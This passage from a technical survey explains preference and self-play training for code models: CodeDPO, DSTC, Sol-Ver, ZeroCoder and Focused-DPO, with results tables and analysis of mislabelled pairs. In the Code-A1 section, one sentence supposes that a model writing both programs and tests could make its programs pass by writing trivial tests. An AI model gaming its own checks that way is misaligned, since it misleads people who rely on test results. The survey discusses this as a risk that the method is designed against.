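CodeDPO began with about 100,000 functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code. A language model extracted programming concepts from these functions and used them to write new task descriptions. The model then wrote 15 programs and 15 tests for each task at a temperature of 1.5, a high setting that makes the answers more varied.

The prompt for the tests contained the task description but none of the programs. This avoids the drop in fault detection that Konstantinou and colleagues measured when models write tests after seeing faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also reports this drop.

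For each task, a top-ranked program became the chosen answer and a low-ranked one the rejected answer, unless their scores were too close. This produced 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, at a total cost of about $80. Each pair comes from a different task, whereas the paper counts at most 1,500 different tasks for PLUM and 384 for Code-Optimise.

The paper calls these data self-generated because the same model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, wrote all the programs and the tests that ranked them. The researchers then used the data to train eight other models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, so the data were off-policy for those models. The trained models were learning partly from a stronger model's programs, and training on such programs can help even without any rejected answers.

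The ranking is also purely relative. If all 15 programs for a task are wrong, PLUM drops the task (provided its tests catch them), but CodeDPO can still pair the highest-scoring program with a low-scoring one. The filter for close scores does not prevent this, because two wrong programs can pass very different numbers of tests. *CodeDPO* does not report how many of its 93,000 pairs are tied or reversed.

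### How well the ranking matches correctness

The researchers checked the ranking against HumanEval's own tests using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. They then used each ranking rule to build a set of training pairs and trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small base model, on each set. The benchmark columns give pass@1 in percent.

| How the pairs were made | Correlation with correctness | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
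|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.5 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 48.6 |
| Two programs at random | – | 21.3 | 18.3 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Passes all tests or not | 0.61 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 57.4 | 48.8 |
| Number of tests passed | 0.77 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| Mutual ranking | 0.86 | 42.1 | 38.0 | 61.4 | 53.4 |

The better a rule matched true correctness, the more the model gained. Requiring a program to pass all tests helped little here, probably because one wrong test among 15 is enough to fail every correct program. Random pairs cut the HumanEval score of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from 48.8% to 22.6%. These pairs also contained the stronger model's programs, so training on those programs was not enough to improve the model.

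More samples improve the ranking up to a point. The correlation was 0.74 with 5 programs and tests per problem and 0.86 with 50, but 15 gave almost the same result as 50.

The correlation may be lower than 0.86 on the training data. HumanEval problems are short and people wrote their descriptions with care, while a model wrote the training tasks from lists of concepts. HumanEval's original tests also accept some wrong programs, so this comparison counts those programs as correct.

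### How much the rejected programs add

*CodeDPO* also compares three ways of training on the same ranked data. The SFT runs used only the top-ranked programs. The table gives HumanEval scores.

| Model | Start | SFT on chosen programs | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 31.5 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Phi-2 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 47.6 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

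For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, SFT alone gives about 70% of the gain from DPO, and the rejected programs add the other three points, or five problems out of 164. SFT's share is 79% for Phi-2 and 70% for the larger DeepSeek model. But on MBPP+, SFT accounts for only 34%, 53% and 8% of the three models' gains, respectively, so the value of the rejected programs depends heavily on the benchmark.

In PLUM's experiments, fine-tuning on passing programs lowered the average score. The results probably differ because PLUM's models had already gone through SFT and were then trained on their own programs, while these three were base models learning from a stronger model.

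In its DPO runs, CodeDPO adds a weighted SFT loss on the chosen program to the DPO loss, which counters DPO's tendency to let the probability of good programs fall. The comparison is therefore between SFT alone and SFT combined with DPO, and it does not show how DPO would perform without the SFT term.

KTO did worse than DPO for all three models, and worse than SFT for two of them. PLUM's results were mostly the opposite. KTO's main advantage is that it can use uneven numbers of good and bad programs, but CodeDPO supplies exactly one of each per task.

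The method also helped on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved from 39.9% to 51.9% on the easy problems and from 7.4% to 12.2% on the medium ones, but only from 0.4% to 0.7% on the hard ones. Comparisons with PLUM, using the scores from PLUM's paper, are mixed. On HumanEval, CodeDPO leads by 83.5% to 80.5% with Magicoder-S-DS, but PLUM leads by 71.3% to 67.1% with Magicoder-DS. Both results are weak evidence about which labelling method is better, because CodeDPO's dataset has many more tasks.

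### When programs and tests share a mistake

Suppose that in the `largest` example we replace program C with program D, which has the same bug as B. B and D both pass Tests 1 and 2, and only A passes Test 3. B and D raise the score of the wrong test, which raises their own scores. After two rounds, B and D have 2.5 points each and A has 2.25, and further rounds widen the gap. A is the only correct program, but it has the lowest score, so it becomes the rejected answer in a reversed pair.

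*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, had the same weakness. It used model-written tests to choose the best of many programs after generation, without any training. It grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests, then scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed. With 100 programs per problem, this raised the HumanEval score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

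Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass can make up for bad tests. On a HumanEval problem that asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, and 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226. Counting tests alone would have picked a wrong program, but CodeT's score picked a correct one. On another problem, CodeT's score picked a wrong program when counting tests would have picked a correct one. The description asked for "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first number plus the last. Four programs instead added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552, while three correct programs passed 158 tests, for a score of 474.

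CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that on 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the older model code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. They attributed about 20% of these failures to ambiguous descriptions, untested edge cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

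*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike wrong programs are on 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, by comparing which tests each program passed. Most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, while human programs differed much more. The measure overstates how often programs share a bug, because two programs that each fail a different 5% of the tests would also score 0.8. But the models also produced fewer distinct patterns of failure than people did. Combining programs from several models increased the variety, whereas CodeDPO took all its programs and tests from one model.

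CodeDPO's mutual ranking does at least seem to make better use of a small sample than CodeT's score. CodeDPO's researchers trained Magicoder-S-DS on pairs built with each of three rules. Its HumanEval result rose from 73.2% to 76.2% with CodeT's score, 78.7% with a count of passed tests and 83.5% with mutual ranking. CodeT's score relies on groups of identical programs, which are small when there are only 15 programs. In the first `largest` example, it would leave A and B tied because each is alone in its group.

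### What theory says about unreliable tests

In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) worked out when such selection rules succeed. They assume that correct programs all pass the same tests, and that a wrong program passes each test with a fixed probability, which is lower for wrong tests than for correct ones. Counting passed tests then works well when there are many correct tests, because a wrong program is likely to fail at least one. If the number of wrong programs grows while the tests stay fixed, one will eventually do at least as well as the correct programs by luck, and the rule's accuracy falls towards zero.

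Sampling more programs can make CodeT more or less likely to choose correctly. Suppose that 30% of the programs are correct and pass six tests, while 40% share one misreading of the problem and pass five. In a large sample, the scores of the two groups are in the ratio $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$ to $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$, so CodeT picks the wrong group, and drawing more programs makes that choice more certain. If the correct group had the larger product, drawing more programs would make CodeT more reliable.

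The B4 method calculates which group is most probably correct, given prior assumptions about how often programs and tests are wrong. One assumption is that wrong programs seldom pass wrong tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a model misreads a problem, because the wrong tests may then match exactly what the wrong programs do. B4 beat CodeT by a relative 6% to 12% on average. On the hardest contest problems, where fewer than half of the programs were correct, it raised the share of correct choices from 16.0% to as much as 24.0%.

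A more precise calculation would not solve this. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, replaced B4's shortcut with an exact calculation of each program's chance of being correct. At B4's usual settings, the two versions chose the same programs in all 6,456 comparisons. Once the table of passes and failures is fixed, improvement has to come from better tests or better prior beliefs.

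Newer models have also changed which simple rule works best. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* compared several rules on ten programs and ten test suites per problem. On a set of quantum programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 42.0% when the program was chosen at random, 51.3% when CodeT chose it, and 54.1% when the choice was the program that passed the most tests. Counting passed tests also beat B4. But on BigCodeBench Hard, CodeT raised the same model's score only from 37.2% to 37.3%.

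The paper traces much of the difficulty to the task descriptions. In a second experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters repeatedly revised its programs after seeing test results. Its final score on BigCodeBench Hard was 30.7 points lower with its own tests than with the benchmark's tests. The gap was 16.1 points on the quantum problems and almost zero on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs. When the researchers added a description of the tests and some examples to the quantum problems, the gain from revising with self-written tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

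CodeDPO's tasks are invented, so their creators can decide what each one means. Adding a few sample inputs and outputs to each description might prevent more reversed pairs than improving the ranking formula.

### Speed as a preference label

Two correct programs tie on correctness, but one may be much faster. In an example from *SkelDPO* (Yu and Lyu, 2026), a program that removes duplicates from a list with Python's built-in `set()` takes 3 milliseconds, and one that compares elements in nested loops takes 27. Such large differences are not typical. When Yu and Lyu collected 300 correct programs for one contest problem, most were no more than 1.5 times as fast as the slowest, and only a few reached three times its speed.

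CodeDPO also uses this ranking to label programs by speed. It treats the tests that the top-ranked program passes as credible and adds up each program's running time on them. The fastest program becomes the chosen answer and the slowest becomes the rejected one. A program that fails a credible test is assigned a maximum time, so some programs labeled slow may be incorrect instead. If the top-ranked program is wrong, its errors also affect which tests count as credible.

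After training, the models' programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and between 20% and 45% of them were at least 10% faster than before. The researchers measured this only on problems that a model solved both before and after training, and repeated each measurement five times. For Phi-2, the average running time on HumanEval+ fell from 0.250 to 0.172 seconds. These gains are much larger than those of Gee and colleagues, who reached at most 6% with Code-Optimise. But the models trained on the speed pairs and the correctness pairs together, so the speed pairs may not account for the whole speedup.

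A small difference in running time can easily come from whatever else the computer is running. Yu and Lyu therefore ran each program 50 times and accepted the timing only if the standard deviation was below 1% of the mean. They excluded programs that stayed unstable after further attempts, and repeated the measurement in five separate processes. For each problem with at least ten correct programs, they labelled the fastest five as efficient and the slowest five as inefficient.

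SkelDPO also tries to teach the model which parts of a program make it fast. It keeps the tokens that all five fast programs share and masks the rest, leaving a "skeleton". It then does the same for the slow programs. The model trains on pairs of full programs and pairs of skeletons, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 in the loss. The table shows results on Mercury, a set of 256 LeetCode problems. The speed score ranks each working program's running time against reference solutions.

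| Model | Pass@1: full programs only | Pass@1: SkelDPO | Speed score: full programs only | Speed score: SkelDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 38.3 | 41.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 43.4 | 47.7 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 69.9 | 72.3 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 46.9 | 48.4 | 32.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.3 | 63.3 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Yu and Lyu label their runs on full programs "CodeDPO", but in their tests of the loss weights, these runs are SkelDPO with the skeleton weight set to zero. The comparison therefore shows what the skeletons add and gives little evidence about the mutual ranking of programs and tests.

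Most of the higher speed scores also seem to come from solving more problems. If a failed program counts as zero, dividing the speed score by pass@1 gives the average for working programs. With SkelDPO, that average falls from 0.74 to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Across the five models, it rises for two and falls for three. On Mercury, the skeletons made the models more accurate, but there is little sign that they made correct programs faster.

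## Pairs from a model's own programs and tests (DSTC)

StarCoder2-15B, an open model with 15 billion parameters, wrote both the programs and the tests in the public dataset that Liu and colleagues checked with a larger model. Every program had passed its tests, but only 48% of the answers were correct.

The dataset comes from SelfCodeAlign, a method in which a model writes several answers to each task, each with its own tests, and a developer keeps one answer that passes. This filter is still better than none. In one experiment in *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), SFT on passing answers gave a HumanEval+ score of 65.2%, compared with 61.6% for randomly picked answers and 57.9% for failing ones. About 24% of the randomly picked answers passed their own tests.

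DSTC (Direct Preference Learning with Only Self-Generated Tests and Code) is designed to make better use of these unreliable tests. Like the mutual ranking in CodeDPO, it runs every program against every test. But the model being trained writes all the programs and tests, without help from a stronger model.

### The four selection rules

For each task, the model writes several answers, each with a program and a test. DSTC then applies four rules in order:

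1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest test that the chosen program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
3. The rejected test is the easiest test that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test.

Here is an example with three programs and three tests.

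| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | passes | passes | passes | 3 |
| Program 2 | passes | passes | fails | 2 |
| Program 3 | passes | fails | fails | 1 |
| Programs that pass | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Program 1 is the chosen program because it passes the most tests. Test 3 is the chosen test because only Program 1 passes it. Test 1 can't be the rejected test, since no program fails it. Of the other two, Test 2 is easier, so it is the rejected test. Only Program 3 fails Test 2, so it is the rejected program. In the resulting pair, Program 1 with Test 3 is chosen and Program 3 with Test 2 is rejected.

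The last two rules make sense because most programs usually fail a wrong test. If most programs pass a test, the test is probably right, and a program that fails it probably has a bug. The rule for the chosen program is weaker because, like CodeDPO's ranking, it sets no minimum. DSTC can choose a program that passes one test out of ten, as long as no other program does better.

### Why DSTC joins each program to its test

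DSTC doesn't train on the programs alone. Each answer in the training data consists of a program, a sentence saying that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and then the test. (An assertion is a line of code that checks for an expected result.)

Running a program on a questionable test shows whether the program passes that test, even though it can't show that the program is correct. In every DSTC pair, the chosen program passes the test printed below it and the rejected program fails the test printed below it. Liu and colleagues wanted each pair to have at least this reliable difference, even when both programs are correct or both are wrong.

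Joining also changes what DPO can learn from a pair. If $y$ is the program and $z$ is the test, the log-ratio of the joined answer is, leaving out the fixed sentence in between,

$$\rho(y, z) = \rho(y) + \rho(z \mid y)$$

The DPO loss depends only on this sum, so training can lower the loss by making the chosen test more likely and the rejected test less likely, without changing how the model writes programs. Some of the training then changes how the model writes tests, which HumanEval and the other benchmarks do not measure.

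### When the hardest test is wrong

A test can be hard because it checks a tricky case or because its expected output is wrong. The table of passes and failures does not distinguish between the two. Requiring the chosen program to pass the test does not help if the program and the test share a mistake.

In the original `largest(nums)` example, the faulty program B passes both Test 1 and Test 2, which wrongly expects 0 for `[-4, -2]`. The correct program A passes only Test 1, and C passes neither. With just these two tests, DSTC chooses B and Test 2, because only B passes Test 2. It rejects C and Test 1. The resulting pair leaves out A, the only correct program, and its chosen answer teaches the model that the largest of −4 and −2 is 0.

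DSTC's prompt, like PLUM's, asks for the program before the tests, which makes such shared mistakes more likely. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that could see the code made little use of the task description. Adding the description improved fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Most other programs will fail a test that copies an unusual bug, and the second rule favours such tests.

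Later work treats false agreement between a program and a test as a separate problem. *CoSPlay* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's programs and self-written tests together while the model answers a question, without any training. Unlike DSTC, the method includes a step for breaking up false agreement.

### How many pairs are in the right order

Liu and colleagues checked DSTC's pairs for StarCoder2-15B with new tests written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They report how often the chosen program passed, how often the rejected program passed, and how often only the chosen program passed. These three numbers determine the shares of pairs in which both programs passed, neither passed, or only the rejected one passed.

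| Share of pairs, in percent | DSTC | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program correct | 51.9 | 45.1 |
| Rejected program correct | 16.7 | 23.1 |
| Right order: only the chosen program correct | 36.9 | 26.2 |
| Tied: both correct | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| Tied: both wrong | 46.4 | 50.7 |
| Reversed: only the rejected program correct | 1.7 | 4.2 |

For DSTC, the chosen program is correct in 51.9% of pairs. The chosen program is correct and the rejected program is wrong in 36.9%, so both are correct in 51.9 − 36.9 = 15.0%. The rejected program is correct in 16.7%, so the pair is reversed, with only the rejected program correct, in 16.7 − 15.0 = 1.7%. Both programs are wrong in the remaining 100 − 36.9 − 15.0 − 1.7 = 46.4%. The same steps give the baseline figures. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they made the baseline pairs.

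The paper's text instead describes the 36.9% as the share of pairs in which both programs pass or both fail. That cannot be right, because the same reading doesn't fit the baseline's 26.2%. If 26.2% of the baseline pairs were tied, the other 73.8% would be either in the right order or reversed. The baseline's chosen programs are correct 22.0 points more often than its rejected ones, so 47.9% of pairs would be in the right order. Each of those pairs needs a correct chosen program, but only 45.1% of the chosen programs are correct.

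More than 60% of DSTC's pairs are tied, meaning that both programs are correct or both are wrong. In almost half of all pairs, the model learns to prefer one wrong program over another. DSTC is much better at avoiding reversed pairs. When exactly one program is correct, it orders the pair correctly 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the baseline. Its rejected labels are more reliable than its chosen ones, since about 83% of the rejected programs are wrong but only 52% of the chosen programs are correct. All these figures depend on DeepSeek-Coder-V2's tests, which contain errors.

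Joining each program to a test helps with some of the tied pairs, in which both programs are correct or both are wrong. In 15.0% of the pairs, both are correct. If each input has only one right output, the chosen test in these pairs must be right because a correct program passes it, and the rejected test must be wrong because a correct program fails it. The chosen program and test together are then better than the rejected ones, even though the programs don't differ in quality. In the 46.4% of pairs where both programs are wrong, this order isn't guaranteed, because the chosen test may miss the program's bug or expect the same wrong output.

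### What training on the pairs gained

Liu and colleagues trained StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, which had already undergone SFT on the dataset whose answers were 48% correct. They reused the same tasks with new programs and tests, and compared DSTC with ordinary DPO and KTO. The scores are pass@1 in percent, and the fourth column gives DSTC's gain with DPO as a number of problems. In BigCodeBench, "Complete" tasks have structured descriptions and "Instruct" tasks have plain instructions.

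| Benchmark | Start | DSTC with DPO | Problems gained | Plain DPO | DSTC with KTO | Plain KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 74.4 | 4 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 62.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 62.2 | 66.5 | 7 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 54.3 |
| MBPP | 75.2 | 76.4 | about 5 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| MBPP+ | 60.9 | 61.9 | about 4 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| BigCodeBench Complete | 45.1 | 47.5 | about 27 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
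| Complete, Hard subset | 14.9 | 16.2 | 2 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct | 37.6 | 37.9 | about 3 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 38.1 |
| Instruct, Hard subset | 12.2 | 12.8 | 1 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |

DSTC beat the starting model on every benchmark with both training methods, but most of the gains are small. The largest is about 27 of the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench Complete, where plain DPO gained about 17. Plain DPO beat DSTC on three benchmarks.

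The difference is much larger with KTO. The model trained with plain KTO solved 15 fewer HumanEval problems than the starting model, while the one trained with DSTC and KTO solved three more. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop. If plain KTO used the baseline pairs, 23% of its rejected programs were correct, compared with 17% for DSTC. That difference seems too small to explain an 18-problem gap, so the training settings may also have contributed.

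DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct also improved on most benchmarks after DSTC with DPO. Its HumanEval score rose from 77.4% to 79.9%, a gain of four problems, and its HumanEval+ score rose by three problems. It gained about three problems on MBPP, five on MBPP+, eight on BigCodeBench Complete, and four and five on the two Hard subsets. However, its score on the full BigCodeBench Instruct set fell from 42.0% to 41.0%, a loss of 12 problems, which is more than it gained on any other benchmark.

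Liu and colleagues do not report rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the chosen programs. Their results therefore can't show how much the rejected programs contributed.

### Whether both parts are necessary

Liu and colleagues conclude that the selection rules and the joining are both necessary, because removing either one lowers performance. Their results from StarCoder2-15B with DPO support this for selection but not clearly for joining.

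| Benchmark | Full DSTC | Without joining | Without selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 66.5 | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| MBPP | 76.4 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| MBPP+ | 61.9 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| BigCodeBench Complete | 47.5 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
| Complete, Hard subset | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct | 37.9 | 38.4 | 37.5 |
| Instruct, Hard subset | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

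Without the selection rules, seven of the eight scores fall. The model solves seven fewer problems on HumanEval+, which erases the entire gain there. Without joining, four scores fall, three rise and one stays the same. The clearest loss is four problems on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench, the model solves about six fewer problems in the Complete version and about six more in the Instruct version. Joining may help a little, but these results are also consistent with it having no effect.

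### Training the test writer as well (Sol-Ver)

DSTC collects its programs and tests once, so the tests are only as good as the model was before training. Later researchers have tried self-play, in which one model writes both programs and tests and improves at both. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and calls the method Sol-Ver, for solver and verifier.

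The model solved 38.6% of the problems in MBPP, but only 18.6% of its test suites agreed fully with a correct solution. Having the model reason step by step and taking the most common of several predicted outputs raised that share to 31.4%. Using even these better tests to pick the best of several programs reduced the share of problems solved to 35.0%. DSTC's first rule also picks a program by its results on tests the model wrote, so it may do similar harm with a weak model.

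Sol-Ver starts with about 103,000 tasks that the model writes itself, using open-source code as inspiration. The model writes programs, then test inputs, then predicts the expected outputs from the task description and the inputs. If at least one program passes all of a task's tests, which happened for only 45% of tasks in the first round, Lin and colleagues treat that program and those tests as correct. They use these programs and tests for SFT, then run DPO with two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the chosen answer is a passing program and the rejected answer is a program that failed. In the other, the chosen answer is the output in an accepted test and the rejected answer is a different output that the model predicted for the same input.

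*O1-CODER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used DPO to train a separate model to write tests. The rejected tests were correct tests with their expected outputs shuffled. The share of the model's tests that agreed with correct solutions rose from 80.8% after SFT to 89.2% after DPO. But this model had access to a correct solution, whereas Sol-Ver has only the model's own answers.

Lin and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds. The table gives scores in percent. "Wrong programs accepted" is the false positive rate of the model's tests.

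| Measure | Start | Round 1, SFT | Round 1, DPO | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: problems solved | 38.6 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| MBPP: expected outputs correct | 42.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| MBPP: wrong programs accepted | 12.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| LiveCodeBench: problems solved | 18.2 | 24.9 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: expected outputs correct | 20.1 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
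| LiveCodeBench: wrong programs accepted | 20.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 18.6 |

The model improved more at writing tests than at writing programs. One task was to find the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. After the first round, the model wrote a test with 3 minutes as the expected answer for 3,781 seconds. The expected answer was 61 after the second round and 63, which is correct, after the third.

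Most of the improvement in programs came in the first round. On LiveCodeBench, the first SFT stage produced about three-quarters of the total gain. On MBPP, that stage added nothing, the first DPO stage added 2.2 points, and two more rounds added only 0.2. If better tests led to much better programs, the later rounds should have helped more.

Lin and colleagues also tested training on less certain pairs. Requiring the chosen program to pass every test gave 12,525 pairs, and DPO on these raised the MBPP score to 40.8%. Accepting any program that passed at least one test and beat the rejected one gave 25,525 pairs, but the score was 36.0%, lower than before training. Requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring a perfect one. DSTC might therefore benefit from a minimum pass rate for its chosen programs.

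### Self-play with reinforcement learning

Researchers have since moved self-play from preference pairs to reinforcement learning. The model keeps writing new programs and tests and receives a reward for each. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models this way in *ZeroCoder*. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and a selection rule decides which programs are probably correct. One such rule, like DSTC's first, picks the programs that pass the most tests.

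The selected programs receive a reward. A test receives a reward if a selected program passes it, and a larger one if many mutants of that program (copies with small deliberate changes) fail it. This discourages trivial tests without favouring tests that most programs fail. But if the selected program is wrong, a test with the same bug still receives the reward.

The table shows average scores over six sets of programming problems. In the two columns marked "programs only", the model learned only to write programs. The methods in the last two columns use some correct answers.

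| Model | Start | Programs only, fixed tests | Programs only, new tests | Both roles, most tests passed | Both roles, ten labelled problems | Trained with correct solutions and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 35.1 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Training only the program writer lowered all three models' scores, while training both roles raised them. This suggests that improving the test writer matters, but the two setups also used different rewards. The "programs only" runs rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so a single wrong test could leave every correct program without a reward.

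Selecting the programs that passed the most tests raised the 7B model's average by only 0.4 points. The best rule that used no labelled data, a version of B4, raised it by 5.1. Fan and colleagues found that fixed rules can become less accurate during training, because the quality of the programs and tests changes while the rules' assumptions stay the same. They therefore readjusted B4 at every step, using ten problems with known solutions and tests. The three models then scored within about a point of the same models trained with correct solutions and tests for every problem, and the 4B model scored slightly higher. However, the averages give a lot of weight to small sets of problems. A third of the 7B model's 7.5-point gain comes from solving nine more problems in a set of 60.

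Most of the 7B model's gain depended on rewarding tests for catching mutants. The model scored 42.2% with that reward and 35.3% without it, which is close to its starting score.

A model that writes both the programs and the tests could also make its programs pass by writing trivial tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that this becomes a danger when the test writer can see the program, so they trained two separate models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for writing tests that the programs fail. Across HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, the 3-billion-parameter version averaged 66.2%, compared with 64.7% for self-play by one model and 65.1% for training on existing tests. At 7 billion parameters, the three averages were within 0.4 points of each other. The two-model method also needs a correct solution for every problem, which it uses to replace wrong expected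 outputs in the tests.

### Self-play that still needs correct tests

Other self-play methods are given no correct programs but still rely on existing tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CURE, which uses these tests to decide which of the model's programs are correct. A new test earns a reward for each wrong program it catches, provided that every correct program passes it. This is similar to DSTC's search for the hardest test, except that a test that copies a bug loses its reward if it rejects a correct program. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) cautions that training without correct code can still depend on correct answers of other kinds.

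*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by not having the model write any. One model writes both programs and inputs meant to make them crash or run forever. An input counts as good if some programs fail on it and others do not, and the model learns to write such inputs through KTO. It learns to write programs through SFT on those that survive and also pass at least 80% of the problem's existing tests.

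After five rounds, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests. The existing tests remain necessary because many wrong programs never crash. Program B in the `largest` example returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, so searching for inputs that make it crash would not expose its bug.

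## Finding the part of a program that fails (Target-DPO and STEP-KTODER)

PLUM, CodeDPO and DSTC label each program as a whole. Even a correct label does not show which lines caused a failure, and most lines of a failing program are usually fine.

*Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Two 17-line programs are meant to check whether the area between two squares is a prime number. They differ only in line 16, where the correct program computes `x * x - y * y` and the faulty one computes `x * y - (x - y) * (x - y)`. If a developer pairs these programs for DPO, the same working function for recognising primes appears in both the chosen and the rejected answer.

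### How DPO can penalise correct code

Each program in such a pair has three parts: the shared code before the difference (the prefix $p$), the differing code ($m_w$ in the chosen program and $m_l$ in the rejected one), and the shared code after it (the suffix $s$). A program's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the gap in the DPO loss splits into

$$\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = \big[\rho(m_w \mid p) - \rho(m_l \mid p)\big] + \big[\rho(s \mid p, m_w) - \rho(s \mid p, m_l)\big]$$

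The prefix cancels because it is the same text in the same context, but the suffix does not, because it follows different code in the two programs. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the correct line 17 less likely after the faulty line 16. Ren and colleagues argue that the model should not learn this, since the rest of the program should stay the same whether or not line 16 has a bug.

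The following made-up log-ratios show both effects.

| Part | Chosen program | Rejected program | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code before the error | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Differing line | +0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Shared code after the error | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Whole program | −2 | −7 | 5 |

As in the first worked example, a gap of 5 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47. But 1.5 of the 5 points come from penalising correct code after the error. The shared prefix has also become 7.4 times less likely, which does not affect the loss. The chosen program as a whole is 7.4 times less likely than before training, even though the loss has fallen.

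*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and says it is not necessarily a problem, but shows that the drop can be severe even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO often makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) names similarity between the two answers as an important cause, which makes code especially prone to it.

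One remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen program, as CodeDPO does. Wu and colleagues call the result the RPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the example, the DPO loss has fallen by 0.22, but the SFT term has risen by 2 because the chosen program's log-ratio is −2. With $\alpha = 1$, the total loss is higher than at the start, which strongly discourages making the chosen program less likely. The SFT term does not remove the penalty on correct lines in the rejected program, so the methods below change that part of the loss.

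### Penalising only up to the error (Focused-DPO)

In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a short stretch of code determines if a program works. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write ten programs and ten tests per task and ranked them with CodeDPO's method. They then looked for a correct and an incorrect program that differed widely in rank but shared a long prefix and suffix.

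Next, the researchers gave the model the shared prefix plus one version of the differing code and asked it to finish the program. It succeeded in 90.0% of attempts with the correct version and 3.2% with the faulty one. The 3.2% is unsurprising, because a model that writes from left to right cannot go back and delete a bug. The 90.0% is more informative, because it suggests that the rest of the program was easy. The shared suffix was almost as common in incorrect programs (79%) as in correct ones (85%). The researchers had selected pairs with a concentrated difference, so these figures do not show how often real failures are concentrated in this way.

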